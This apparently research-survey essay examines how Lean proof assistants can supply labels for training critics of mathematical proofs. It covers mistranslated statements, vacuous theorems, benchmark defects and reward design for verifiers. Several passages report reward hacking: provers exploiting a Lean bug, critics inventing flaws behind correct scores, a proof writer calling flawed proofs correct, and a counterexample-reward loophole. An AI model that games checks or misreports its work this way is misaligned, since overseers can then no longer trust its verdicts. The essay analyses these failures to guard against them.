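theorem evt {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
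    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by sorry
```

Suppose the translator leaves out `hne`, the assumption that K has at least one element. The statement still compiles and looks right, but it is false. The empty set is compact and every function is continuous on it, yet it contains no x where f could reach a maximum. The English sentence also omits "nonempty", because mathematicians take it for granted, so the false version is closer to the English wording than the correct one is.

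Now suppose the translator keeps `hne` but swaps the quantifiers, so that the conclusion reads `∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`. This only requires that for each y there is some x where f is at least as large, and x = y always works. The proof takes one line and uses neither compactness nor continuity.

These two mistakes cause opposite errors in a critic's labels. If `hne` is missing, no formal proof exists, and a pipeline that treats failure to find one as evidence of an error would reject a correct prose proof. If the quantifiers are swapped, Lean accepts the theorem, and a careless pipeline could mark any prose proof of the extreme value theorem as sound.

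### Theorems about nothing

A theorem is vacuous if its hypotheses contradict each other. It is then true whatever it concludes, and a prover can prove it just by deriving the contradiction. An early version of CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, had a problem about the smallest period N of a sequence. The Lean version assumed that no number below N, including 0, was a period. But 0 is trivially a period of every sequence, so the assumption could never hold.

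*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) reports a subtler case from formalizing the NIST Digital Library of Mathematical Functions. The source lists the zeros of a Fresnel integral in one quarter of the complex plane, ordered by absolute value. The Lean version assumed a list of the same zeros ordered by real part. No such list exists, because some of the zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none can come first. Lean accepted the proof, and every model judge in the study accepted the translation.

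A mechanical check caught the error by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and compiling the proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, probably because the hypotheses are contradictory.

### Draft, compile, repair, compare

Statement autoformalization usually runs as a loop. A model drafts a Lean statement with `sorry` in place of the proof, which isn't needed yet. If Lean reports an error, the model uses the message to revise the draft. Once the draft compiles, a test compares its meaning with the prose, and a draft that fails goes back to the model or to a person.

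Repairing a formal statement until it compiles can change its meaning, because the compiler accepts any well-formed statement. *LEAN-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on all 1,966 exercises in a graduate algebra textbook. With a single attempt per exercise, GPT-5 produced at least one compiling statement for 44.1% of them. OpenAI's Codex agent, which used GPT-5 and saw the error messages, reached 95.5%. Claude Opus 4.7, which nobody had calibrated against experts, then judged the files. The share it called faithful rose only from 45.1% to 51.2%, while the share it called vacuous rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Some of the repairs may have been harmless, because the judge also graded files that didn't compile and could call a draft faithful before its syntax errors were fixed.

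In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a better test. Their GPT-5.2 agent translated 227 statements from university textbooks. 87.2% of the translations compiled, but only 57.7% passed a comparison with the prose. When they switched the agent's tools on and off, Lean's feedback accounted for most of the gain in compilation, but nearly half of the additional translations that compiled failed the comparison.

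### How to compare meanings, and what each test misses

In back-translation, one model translates the Lean statement into English without seeing the original sentence, and another compares the translation with the original. Mei and Douglas also strip out the comments, so the translator has to work from the code. Back-translation can't expose a mistake that disappears in English. For example, a literal back-translation of the extreme value theorem without the hypothesis `hne` is more or less the textbook sentence.

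A model judge compares the prose and the Lean code directly. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each grade a translation from 0 to 10, and accepted it only if both gave at least 9. To test this rule, three people reviewed 59 outputs of Aristotle, a formal reasoning system from the company Harmonic. The rule matched the human majority on 54. The majority agreed with 44 of its 46 acceptances, but only 4 of its 7 rejections of statements that compiled. Strict judges like these rarely accept a wrong translation, but they also reject some good ones.

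#### Proving two statements equivalent

A more formal test uses a prover to show that a new translation and a trusted reference imply each other. But any two theorems imply each other, because a prover can prove either one without using the other. The extreme value theorem and the version with swapped quantifiers are both true, so Lean can certify them as equivalent. Zhang and colleagues therefore also required each proof to use the statement it assumed. Their method certified 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations and left the other 70 unsettled.

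Mohammad and Sheikh check translations without a reference to compare them against. A model writes short claims, called probes, that should follow from the prose or imply it, and Lean tests whether the same implications hold for the translation. On statements with planted errors, this method caught 89.6% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 3%. At the same false-alarm rate, a model judge caught 63.3% and back-translation caught 58.9%.

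The probes have the same logical weakness as the equivalence test. With a perfect prover, all true statements would have the same relation to every probe, so the method could not distinguish the extreme value theorem from its trivial variant. It can separate true statements only because each proof search stops after 30 seconds, so better provers would make it worse at this.

Mohammad and Sheikh also report a case their probes missed. In the prose, a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, but the translation replaces groups with monoids, which need not have inverses. They class this as a difference of convention that no probe can detect, but it is a mathematical error, because the monoid version is false. Addition, as a map from pairs of natural numbers to natural numbers, sends only (0, 0) to 0 but sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1, and this counterexample would have made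 a good probe.

#### Numerical and vacuity checks

Mei and Douglas's numerical check turns a Lean statement into ordinary code, samples points from its domain and tests whether the claim holds there. It caught a false textbook claim about how fast a Taylor series converges, with f(z) = eᶻ as the counterexample. Every other method in the study had passed that statement, and the Lean did match the prose. The check can't handle limits or infinite sums. It also misses a translation whose domain is too small, because the claim holds at every point it samples.

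The vacuity check needs a finished proof. For a statement without one, it can only look for suspiciously easy proofs, and it wrongly flags identities that are true by definition.

Mei and Douglas combined these checks with back-translation and a GPT-5.5 judge, accepting a statement only if none of them objected. They compared the combination with GPT-5.5 alone:

| Dataset | Wrong among accepted: GPT-5.5 | Wrong among accepted: combined | Correct but flagged: GPT-5.5 | Correct but flagged: combined |
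|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | 15.7% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues' data | 4.4% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| ProofNet | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

An added check can only remove statements from the accepted set, so some improvement was likely whatever the checks were. On ProofNet, the mechanical checks caught only 3 bad statements beyond the 183 that the language models had already flagged. They helped more on Zhang and colleagues' data, mostly by finding errors in the source. Expert review of that data found real defects in 61 of the flagged statements that the dataset labeled correct, about two-thirds of them, so the false-alarm rate is lower than it looks.

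This trade looks worthwhile for training critics, because accepting a wrong statement can corrupt every label derived from it, while discarding a statement wastes some computation.

### How often are translations wrong?

The published rates vary widely, partly because the studies measure different things:

| Study | Translator and material | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammad and Sheikh | An unnamed autoformalizer, graduate analysis | People | 19% changed the meaning |
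| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 agent, university textbooks | Two models, then people | At least 27% of compiling statements wrong |
| Lee and colleagues | Codex agent on GPT-5, graduate algebra | Claude Opus 4.7 | 49% of files not fully faithful |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, university textbooks | GPT-5.2, then newer models | 4 errors found in 454 translations |

The 19% comes from a pilot that Mohammad and Sheikh describe only briefly, so it is hard to know how well it applies to any particular system. The last row is the most relevant to current practice. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the statements from each of the two newer models, compared with 21% of its own single-attempt translations. It rejected 54 of the newer models' compiling translations. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed those 54 and found that only 4 were translation errors. Most of the rest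 were GPT-5.2's mistakes as a judge.

The error rate of below 1% is probably an underestimate. The review covered only translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, so it missed any errors that GPT-5.2 accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 also helped review its own translations. The statements come from standard textbooks, and Lean's library already has most of the definitions they need.

Research mathematics is harder to formalize. In *TCSAlgBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 398 theorems from recent computer science papers through compilation, back-translation and a check for trivial encodings, and required approval from both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Only 221 passed, and Yang and colleagues still call those provisional. Mei and Douglas reviewed 617 pairs of prose and Lean from six established research-level formalization projects and found translation defects in 184.

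#### Definitions from earlier in the book

Much of a theorem's meaning depends on text outside it. An exercise in Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook concerns a vector space V. Pages earlier, Axler explains that the scalars can be real or complex, but ProofNet's Lean version of the exercise allows only complex ones. If a whole textbook is formalized this way, later theorems inherit the restriction.

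In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), Feng, Mao and colleagues tested whether models notice such defects. Their dataset, FaithAlign, released in October 2026, contains 460 pairs of prose and Lean with the relevant context attached. Experts linked each phrase to its formal counterpart and marked each link faithful or unfaithful. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models at finding defects, judged whether each pair was faithful overall with a balanced accuracy of 93.1%. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective pairs, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Some of these misses reflect disagreement about which words to highlight, since credit depends on overlap between the model's highlights and the experts'.

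Astra also usually failed to flag pairs that lacked the information needed to judge them. Feng and colleagues removed the context from 85 pairs so that each had both a faithful and an unfaithful reading. Astra marked 28.2% as undecidable and gave a definite verdict on the others. With the context restored, it judged both readings correctly in 96.9% of cases. A labeling pipeline should therefore supply the surrounding text rather than rely on the judge to flag that it is missing.

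### CriticLean, a critic for translations

General-purpose models do most of this judging, but Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained critics specifically for it in *CriticLean*. Each critic reads a problem in prose and a Lean statement, decides whether they match, and explains why.

Peng and colleagues trained Qwen models on 4,000 pairs with expert labels. They fine-tuned some models on these pairs plus augmented examples and general code and mathematics data, 48,000 examples in all. They trained others with GRPO on the 4,000 pairs alone, and some with both methods. In GRPO, an answer earned a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the expert label and its format was correct, and 0 otherwise, regardless of its explanation.

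The critics' test set had 500 new pairs, half of them correct. Fifty of the incorrect pairs don't compile and come with the compiler's error message, which should make them easy to reject.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct pairs accepted | Incorrect pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 94.4% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-8B after GRPO | 79.8% | 90.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.6% | 96.0% | 75.2% |
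| Qwen3-32B after GRPO | 87.0% | 88.4% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no extra training | 89.2% | 95.6% | 82.8% |

GRPO mostly made these models stricter. The larger one rejected many more bad translations, but it also rejected more good ones, and its accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. Fine-tuning helped weaker models more, raising the accuracy of the older Qwen2.5-7B from 60.8% to 69.8%, but no trained critic beat Gemini.

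A strict critic is still useful as a filter. Peng and colleagues ran a small autoformalizer on 300 competition problems and had people check the results. With one attempt per problem, 42.7% of the formal statements were right. Retrying until the statement compiled raised this to 59.0%, and retrying until the critic also approved raised it to 86.0%. The 86.0% figure probably leaves out problems for which the critic never approved a translation. In a separate sample of 500 problems, the critic approved a translation for only 52.8% within 200 attempts. If the two samples are similar, part of the increase from 59.0% to 86.0% comes from dropping the hardest problems.

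Retrying until a critic approves also favors mistakes that the critic misses. The trained 32-billion-parameter critic accepted 14.4% of the incorrect pairs. If its errors were independent, it would accept at least one of ten wrong translations of the same problem 79% of the time. The errors are clearly not independent, since so many problems failed 200 times in a row, but a translation accepted after many attempts still deserves more suspicion than one accepted on the first try. Peng and colleagues used their pipeline to build a public collection of 509,358 statements, whose accuracy in human checks ranged from 69% to 100% depending on the source of the problems. They acknowledge that the critic could be reinforcing its own preferences.

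### A regress

Labels for critics of prose still depend on human or model judgment when they come from Lean, even though avoiding that dependence was Lean's appeal. Someone has to confirm that the Lean code matches the prose, and at scale another critic does this. CriticLean learned to do it from expert labels, while the other pipelines use general-purpose models as judges, whose verdicts are also opinions.

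The judgment can at least be limited to the statement, which usually takes far less work to check than its proof. One careful reading of the statement is enough, however long the formal proof is. Lee and colleagues had each of their 430 released statements prepared by one mathematician and reviewed by another, which was slow but feasible. This kind of check could be enough for a critic trained only on verdicts about whole theorems, provided the formal proofs also followed the prose proofs.

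Step labels lose most of this advantage because each step is a separate statement whose translation must be checked. LeanPRM has about 150,000 steps, too many for two mathematicians to compare with their translations. LeanPRM and FaithSieve both leave the comparison to a model, so the quality of their step labels depends on how good that model is, however reliable the kernel is.

### Defects in the benchmarks

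Faulty statements also distort the scores that researchers use to choose provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings and proved that 398 of the flagged problems had a defect, such as a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses. Some versions share problems, so the 398 count some mistakes more than once. Half of the proven defects, 199, are improper axioms in ProverBench.

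Many of the warnings concern Lean's arithmetic conventions. Dividing by zero gives 0, and with natural numbers 2 − 3 is also 0. When one of these cases arises, a formula can mean something different in Lean than it does on paper.

Automatic proof finds only a fraction of the defects that experts find. In the original ProofNet, the checkers proved defects in 5 of 371 problems, while an expert audit judged 204 of 367 unfaithful. Mei and Douglas used the labels from that audit.

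Defects in formal statements can raise or lower provers' scores. Two provers solved none of 20 problems that the checkers had proved defective. After people corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Other problems are too easy because the Lean version is weaker than the original, and correcting those in ProofNet lowered the provers' scores. A surprisingly easy proof can be a sign of such a mistranslation. The prover Aristotle solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős in a weaker form than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the trivial proof appeared.

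### When the software accepts too much

Even when the formal statement is faithful, the software around the kernel can report success for something that isn't a proof. A bug in Lean, since fixed, let one tactic do this and affected at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover trained by reinforcement learning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained this way to exploit any loophole that raises their reward.

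This is less of a danger for LeanPRM, because its proof writer never receives Lean's verdict and gets no reward when a proof passes. The danger would be greater if a lab trained the proof writer and the critic together.

As standard safeguards, the evaluator runs an up-to-date version of Lean, allows only the usual axioms, bans tactics that rely on compiled code outside the kernel, and rechecks the finished proof with a separate program. The Lean community's comparator tool enforces several of these rules. Unproved statements should use the keyword `proof_wanted` instead of `sorry`, so that later code can't use them as facts. The model must also be unable to alter the theorem it is supposed to prove.

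The forum post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues that people trust formal proofs too readily when an AI system has a reason to cheat. One commenter replies that proof assistants are still much closer to robust than the alternatives, and that the remaining holes exist because of the developers' priorities rather than any basic difficulty. The commenter seems right about soundness, but none of these safeguards would detect a missing hypothesis such as `hne`.

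### The Ramanujan Challenge

A public contest in July and August 2026 gave a rare chance to compare prose and formal proofs of the same results. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues posted two open conjectures and eight number theory problems with unpublished solutions. They received 228 submissions containing 4,802 pages of prose and over a million lines of code (*Ramanujan Challenge Results*, 2026). Most or all of the entrants used AI.

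People graded the prose and the code separately for each of 137 submissions to the eight problems. The code was in Lean, a computer algebra system, or both.

| | Correct | Partial | Major issues | None submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose proof | 54 | 30 | 53 | 0 |
| Code | 25 | 65 | 30 | 17 |

Correct prose was about twice as common as correct code. The standard for code was strict, since a Lean file that assumed a known theorem without proving it counted as partial. All the correct code included Lean.

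Graders checked Lean submissions that might have looked complete because they contained no `sorry` or added axiom. They judged the code correct in 58% of these and the prose correct in 49%. A pipeline that marked the prose as sound whenever the Lean had no such gap would have mislabeled about half of these submissions. Compiling the files and comparing them with the problem would have prevented some of these errors. Of the four Lean submissions graders checked for one of the open conjectures, one was a complete proof, one proved only partial results, and two never stated the conjecture.

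Sorani and colleagues also had three smaller models grade the submissions: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The models wrongly called the work correct in 23.6% of their verdicts on code and 7.1% of their verdicts on prose. Their verdicts on code matched the human grades 54.2% of the time, the same rate they would have reached by always answering "partial". This suggests that formal text may not be easier to judge than prose, although much of the code wasn't Lean and only one person graded each part of a submission.

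The models did better on code when they first received a report on whether it ran, which placeholders and axioms it contained, and how it compared with the prose. Agreement rose to 63.3%, and wrong "correct" verdicts fell to 11.7%. On prose, the same help only made them stricter. They marked down 35.8% of the correct proofs, up from 28.4%, and agreed with the human graders slightly less often than before.

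## Does a correct verdict make a correct critique?

Even if every formal statement is faithful and every step label is right, a proof assistant's labels give only a verdict and the location of an error. A critique also needs a reason, which the labels don't supply, so a critic trained on them isn't penalized for giving a false one.

Two critics could reject step 1 of the earlier flawed proof about squares for different reasons. One points out that 1 and −1 have the same square. The other claims that x² = y² "has no meaning when x is irrational", which is nonsense. If both also mark step 2 as incorrect, as LeanPRM's convention requires, both get the full reward of 1. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues require a reasoning section but don't score its content. Their training also applies the same advantage to every token of an answer, so it makes the nonsense more likely along with the correct labels.

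A critic has an indirect incentive to reason well, because it writes its reasoning before its labels and good reasoning should lead to the right labels more often. Guessing which step is wrong is also harder than guessing the verdict, since LeanPRM's proofs have about 14 steps. But the incentive is weak wherever the critic can spot a bad step from surface cues, such as a long calculation squeezed into one line, and then write any explanation that fits.

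### How often do verdict and reason come apart?

Studies of scalable oversight have mostly measured whether a judge reaches the right verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that this is not enough, because a judge who rejects flawed solutions for the wrong reasons may be relying on cues that stop working on harder problems. Correct verdicts on easy problems would not reveal this. Researchers therefore need ground truth about where the error is and what is wrong there. With that, they could also tell whether a critic, or a model in a debate, is pointing out real flaws or merely persuading the judge.

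The team released five datasets of long solutions with expert annotations, and tested models from 2024 and 2025 on them. One test asked whether a solution was correct or flawed. The other asked whether the model's description of the error matched an expert's, with a Claude model deciding if the two were equivalent. These are the best scores on four of the datasets:

| Dataset | What the model judges | Verdict (F1) | Error identified |
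|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Answers to medical exam questions | 93.7 | 80.4% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Solutions to hard science questions | 79.9 | 69.1% |
| Modified TheoremQA | Solutions to questions that apply a theorem | 87.2 | 87.4% |
| Meta Python650 | Arguments about whether a program is correct | 97.0 | 76.8% |

The fifth dataset, CELS, has expert labels on single sentences about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language.

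The difference between the last two columns doesn't show how many right verdicts had wrong reasons, because F1 and accuracy are different measures and a model that accepts a flawed solution does badly on both tests. The comparison is clearer for GPT-4o, which on GPQA Diamond Plus told flawed solutions from correct ones about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did, but identified the actual error less often. Some mismatches are disagreements about how to describe an error. A single clinician's description matched the reference for only 34.4% of the flawed medical answers.

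The most relevant test uses 294 arguments that give the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason. The best model identified what was wrong in 40.1% of them, about half its rate on the wider set of faulty arguments, and human programmers did so in 26.4%. A wrong reason is evidently hard to notice when the conclusion is right, so a second reader is less likely to catch invented objections.

### What happened when DeepSeek paid only for scores

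*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of a critic whose reasons were not supervised. Its labels came from human experts, but labels from Lean would have left the same problem. The researchers wanted a critic that could grade olympiad proofs written in prose. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a DeepSeek model write proofs and refine them over several rounds, and had mathematical experts score a sample. The experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap.

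Their critic, which they call a verifier, reads a problem and a proof, describes any issues, and ends with a score s′. In the first version of the training, its reward was

R_format · R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

Here s is the expert's score. R_format is 1 if the answer contains a set phrase and a score in the required place, and 0 otherwise.

This reward doesn't depend on the issues, so on a flawed proof the verifier could predict the right score, invent the flaws and still get full reward. Shao and colleagues call this a "critical vulnerability". It is easier to do this with a three-level score than with LeanPRM's step labels, because the verifier doesn't have to find the faulty step.

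#### Adding a meta-verifier

To fix this, the team had experts grade a set of the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. It checks whether each reported defect really exists, whether the analysis describes it accurately, and whether the score fits the defects. An analysis gets 0 if all its reported defects are wrong and 0.5 if only some are. It also gets 0.5 if the defects are real but the wording is inaccurate or the score doesn't fit them. The verifier's new reward was

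R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. Suppose the experts scored the flawed proof about squares 0. Analyses in the right format would then earn:

| Analysis | s′ | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal squares do not imply equal numbers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The real flaw plus an invented one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only an invented flaw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
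| The real flaw, treated as minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No flaw found | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the old reward, the analyses in the first three rows would all have earned 1. The last row looks odd because, under the rubric, the meta-verifier must accept any analysis that reports no defects, even if the proof has obvious ones. R_meta therefore penalizes invented flaws, and R_score penalizes missed ones.

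With the new reward, the average quality of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. If Shao and colleagues had measured only the accuracy of the scores, they would have seen no difference between the two verifiers.

The size of the improvement is less certain because the meta-verifier did the rating, and the verifier had been trained to score well with that same model. Part of the rise could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. The averages also include analyses that reported no defects, which nearly always get full marks. If those made up half the sample, the other half would have averaged 0.70 before and 0.92 after, so invented flaws may have been more common at the start than 0.85 suggests. A rating by experts who had no part in the training would settle both points.

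The team also trained a proof writer against this verifier. When simply asked to write a proof and then assess it, the proof writer tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The team therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof's score and 24% on the self-assessment, which had to predict the score and also pass the meta-verifier. A wrong proof that the writer accurately assesses as wrong receives 0.24, and a wrong proof presented as correct receives 0. Expert graders found that the finished model, using a large amount of computation, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. On problems it couldn't fully solve, it usually identified the real gaps in its own proofs, which is encouraging, though the team doesn't report how often it did so.

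#### Labeling proofs without people

Checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one from scratch, so Shao and colleagues also used meta-verification to label new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports issues, the model writes m reviews. The analysis counts as valid if most of the reviews confirm its findings.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
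4. If none of the analyses contains a confirmed issue, the label is 1. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose n = 8 and k = 2, and three of the eight analyses score a proof 0 while the rest find no problems. If the reviews confirm two of the three, the label is 0. If they confirm one, the proof goes to an expert or is discarded. If they confirm none, the label is 1. This procedure replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training. The team reports that the resulting labels agreed well with expert judgment but doesn't give an agreement rate.

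In LeanPRM, acceptances are more reliable than rejections. Here rejections are more reliable, because each one rests on a specific objection that several reviews confirmed, while an acceptance means only that no analysis found a problem. If each of the eight analyses had an independent 30% chance of catching a real flaw, all eight would miss it about 6% of the time. If the model can't recognize the flaw, all eight will miss it every time, and the next verifier will be trained to accept the proof as sound.

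A second pass must also be allowed to question the objection. *FindTheFlaws* suggests that this is the hard part, and some systems leave it out. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a critic that examines a rewritten version of a proof piece by piece. A second model then reviews each flagged error, but its instructions allow it to dismiss a flag only if the original proof already contains the reasoning flagged as missing or misstated. It may not dismiss a flag because the objection is mathematically wrong. This protects against errors introduced by the rewriting, but an invented objection to a sound step would usually survive.

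### Can a model hold the right verdict and write the wrong explanation?

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) tested whether a critic's reasons can be fixed by working on its internal states instead of its text. In small models, making the states behind an explanation contain the proof assistant's verdict did not make the explanation reflect it.

Their models write a rationale followed by a claim that a program can check. A simple linear classifier takes the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes for each token, averages them over the rationale, and tries to predict the program's output. The training loss is

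L = L_LM + λ_claim · L_claim + λ_cons · L_cons.

L_LM measures how well the model predicts the next token, L_claim how well it predicts the final claim, and L_cons how badly the classifier does. Minimizing L_cons trains the model to make the program's output easy to read from its hidden states.

In one experiment, GPT-2, a model from 2019, took a theorem, a candidate proof and a short rationale as input, and a classifier had to predict whether Lean accepts the proof. Its accuracy was 51% without the extra term and 100% with it. But the data had only six theorem templates, and the rationales came from a few dozen stock sentences. When Ananthula and Kumarappan paired good proofs with rationales for rejecting them, and bad proofs with favorable rationales, the classifier's prediction matched the rationale every time. It had learned to recognize what the rationale asserted, which is much easier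 than judging the proof.

In another experiment, the models described short programs and tagged properties such as running time. The classifier recovered the correct properties from the hidden states 98.6% of the time, against 28.6% without the extra term. The models' written explanations were fluent, but they gave the right running time in only about 18% of cases, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. Given selection sort, which takes time proportional to n², one model produced the correct tag but wrote "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass."

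This is weak evidence about large critics. The models had two to four layers or were versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, about a thirtieth the size of LeanPRM's main critic. More importantly, the training data deliberately paired programs only with explanations of other programs, so the models learned to write mismatched explanations. That would also account for a score below chance.

The experiment does support a narrower conclusion. Raising λ_cons from 1 to 10,000 didn't improve the explanations, because that term scores only the hidden states, not the words. LeanPRM's reward does affect the words, but it gives good and bad explanations the same credit. Neither training signal favors a true explanation over a false one. Finding the correct verdict in a critic's hidden states also isn't evidence that its stated reason is correct.

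### Which reasons can a program check?

Some reasons come with evidence that can be checked without another opinion. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires such evidence by defining a critique as a claim and a witness, which is whatever a checker needs to evaluate the claim within a fixed budget. The witness can be a counterexample, a violated constraint or a failing test for a wrong answer, or two incompatible readings for an ill-posed question. For a missing justification, the witness points to the gap.

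Counterexamples suit a proof assistant best, as when Lean used 1 and −1 to refute step 1 of the flawed proof.

#### Training models to find counterexamples

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, trained models to find counterexamples and prove in Lean that the counterexamples are correct. Little training data existed, so they made their own from true theorems. Suppose a theorem states that any x satisfying H₁ and H₂ also satisfies C. If the proof needs H₁, dropping it leaves a false claim, and the task is to find an x that satisfies H₂ but not C.

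For example, if x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x² = y², then x = y. Without the assumption x ≥ 0, the claim is false, and x = −1, y = 1 is a counterexample. The team produced 575,000 problems from about 322,000 theorems by dropping assumptions like this. They first removed assumptions that the original proof never used. Some of the problems still have no counterexample, because a proof can use an assumption that the theorem doesn't need.

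One model, based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, proposes a counterexample in prose. Another, based on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover, writes the Lean proof. The team repeatedly ran both models on the problems, checked the results in Lean, and trained the models further on their successes. Since early successes were rare, they added partial credit. Any counterexample must violate the dropped assumption, because otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. The reward was therefore

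r = 0.8 · (1 if Lean accepts the counterexample proof) + 0.2 · (1 if Lean accepts a proof that H₁ can fail).

In the example, x = −1 and y = 1 could earn the full score of 1. x = −2 and y = 1 should earn only 0.2, because −2 is negative but the squares differ. Partial credit raised the success rate on validation problems from 43% to 49% with one attempt, and from 47% to 54% with nine.

The team then tested the finished system on three benchmarks. The best competitor in each case was an open-source prover:

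| Claims to refute | Problems | Best competitor, one attempt | Li and colleagues, one attempt | Li and colleagues, nine attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements from textbooks | 1,058 | 127 | 222 | 302 |
| Steps from attempted proofs | 3,000 | 144 | 213 | 295 |
| Faulty formalizations | 3,000 | 111 | 174 | 313 |

The task in the middle row is closest to a critic's job. Even with nine attempts, the system refuted only about a tenth of the steps. The benchmarks contain some mistakes, so some problems may have no counterexample. The system is also built from small models, and the general-purpose models in the comparison, such as GPT-4.1-mini, are well behind current ones. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how many false steps a leading model could refute today.

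The reward also has a loophole. Lean checks a proof that some counterexample exists, and the prover doesn't have to use the one proposed. If the first model proposes x = 2 and y = 3, the prover can use −1 and 1 instead, and the false suggestion still earns credit. Li and colleagues report that their prover often did not use the proposed counterexample, which made the rewards less accurate. Putting the proposed numbers into the formal statement would be a simple repair, because Lean would then have to check that 2² = 3², which fails.

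#### Testing a judge's objections in Lean

Other objections are false in a way that Lean can show. In the translation study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by newer models, and the reviewing models concluded that its reason was mathematically wrong in nine of these cases. The team tried to refute all nine reasons in Lean:

| Outcome | Reasons |
|---|---|
| Lean refuted the reason | 4 |
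| The reason was about whether a definition matched the textbook's | 3 |
| A refutation needed a theorem that Mathlib lacks | 2 |

One of GPT-5.2's wrong reasons concerned a 3-cycle, a permutation that moves three objects around in a circle. The translation built the 3-cycle by combining two swaps, and GPT-5.2 objected that the result went in the opposite direction from the textbook's. Lean can compute the permutation, and its direction matches the textbook's.

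Reviewers had already judged the reasons in these nine cases to be wrong, so the cases don't show how often a typical objection is false. Lean could decide fewer than half of these objections, even though all of them concerned textbook mathematics. Zhang and colleagues also point out that refuting a reason doesn't overturn the verdict, because the translation could have some other defect that GPT-5.2 never mentioned.

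Giving GPT-5.2 the library definitions that each translation used barely helped. It accepted 11 of the 32 wrongly rejected translations, up from 10 without the definitions.

### A reward for proved reasons

These results suggest a reward that pays for a reason only if Lean accepts a formal version of it. For a flawed proof, let A be 1 if the critic gives the right verdict and the right first bad step, and 0 otherwise. Let C be 1 if Lean accepts a proof of the formal reason, and 0 otherwise. Then set

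r = A · (1 + C) / 2.

A critic that rejects step 1 of the flawed proof gets 1 if its reason is proved and 0.5 if its reason is invented. A sound proof has no error to explain, so the critic gets 1 for accepting it and 0 for rejecting it.

The difference matters most when the critic can already locate the error. Suppose it writes eight critiques that all correctly flag step 1, but only three contain a valid counterexample. If the reward depended only on verdict and location, all eight would get 1 and the critic would learn nothing from them. The new reward also requires a valid counterexample, so GRPO gives those three critiques an advantage of about 1.3 and the other five about −0.8. Training then favors critiques that correctly explain why the step is wrong.

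The definition of C can't accept every proved statement, or a critic could object to every step with "2 + 2 = 4". Requiring the reason to imply that the step is false would not help, since any two provable statements imply each other. The safest version accepts only counterexamples, because the critic then has no control over the statement that Lean checks. The critic supplies values, a script puts them into the formal version of the step, and Lean checks whether the assumptions hold and the conclusion fails.

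With this restriction, a critic could not earn the bonus by inventing an objection to a sound step, because a sound step has no counterexample. This holds only if the formal version of the step is faithful to the original. For example, the step "x² = y², so x = y" is correct if the proof has already assumed that x and y are not negative. If the translation leaves that assumption out, Lean will accept x = 1 and y = −1 as a counterexample, even though the original step is correct.

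Even with perfect translation, the reward would miss a lot:

- **The rest of the explanation.** A critic could write that step 1 fails "because multiplication of real numbers is not commutative, for example when x = 1 and y = −1". The numbers are right, so it gets full reward. The reward also ignores whether the critic notices that the theorem is still true and only step 1 needs repair.
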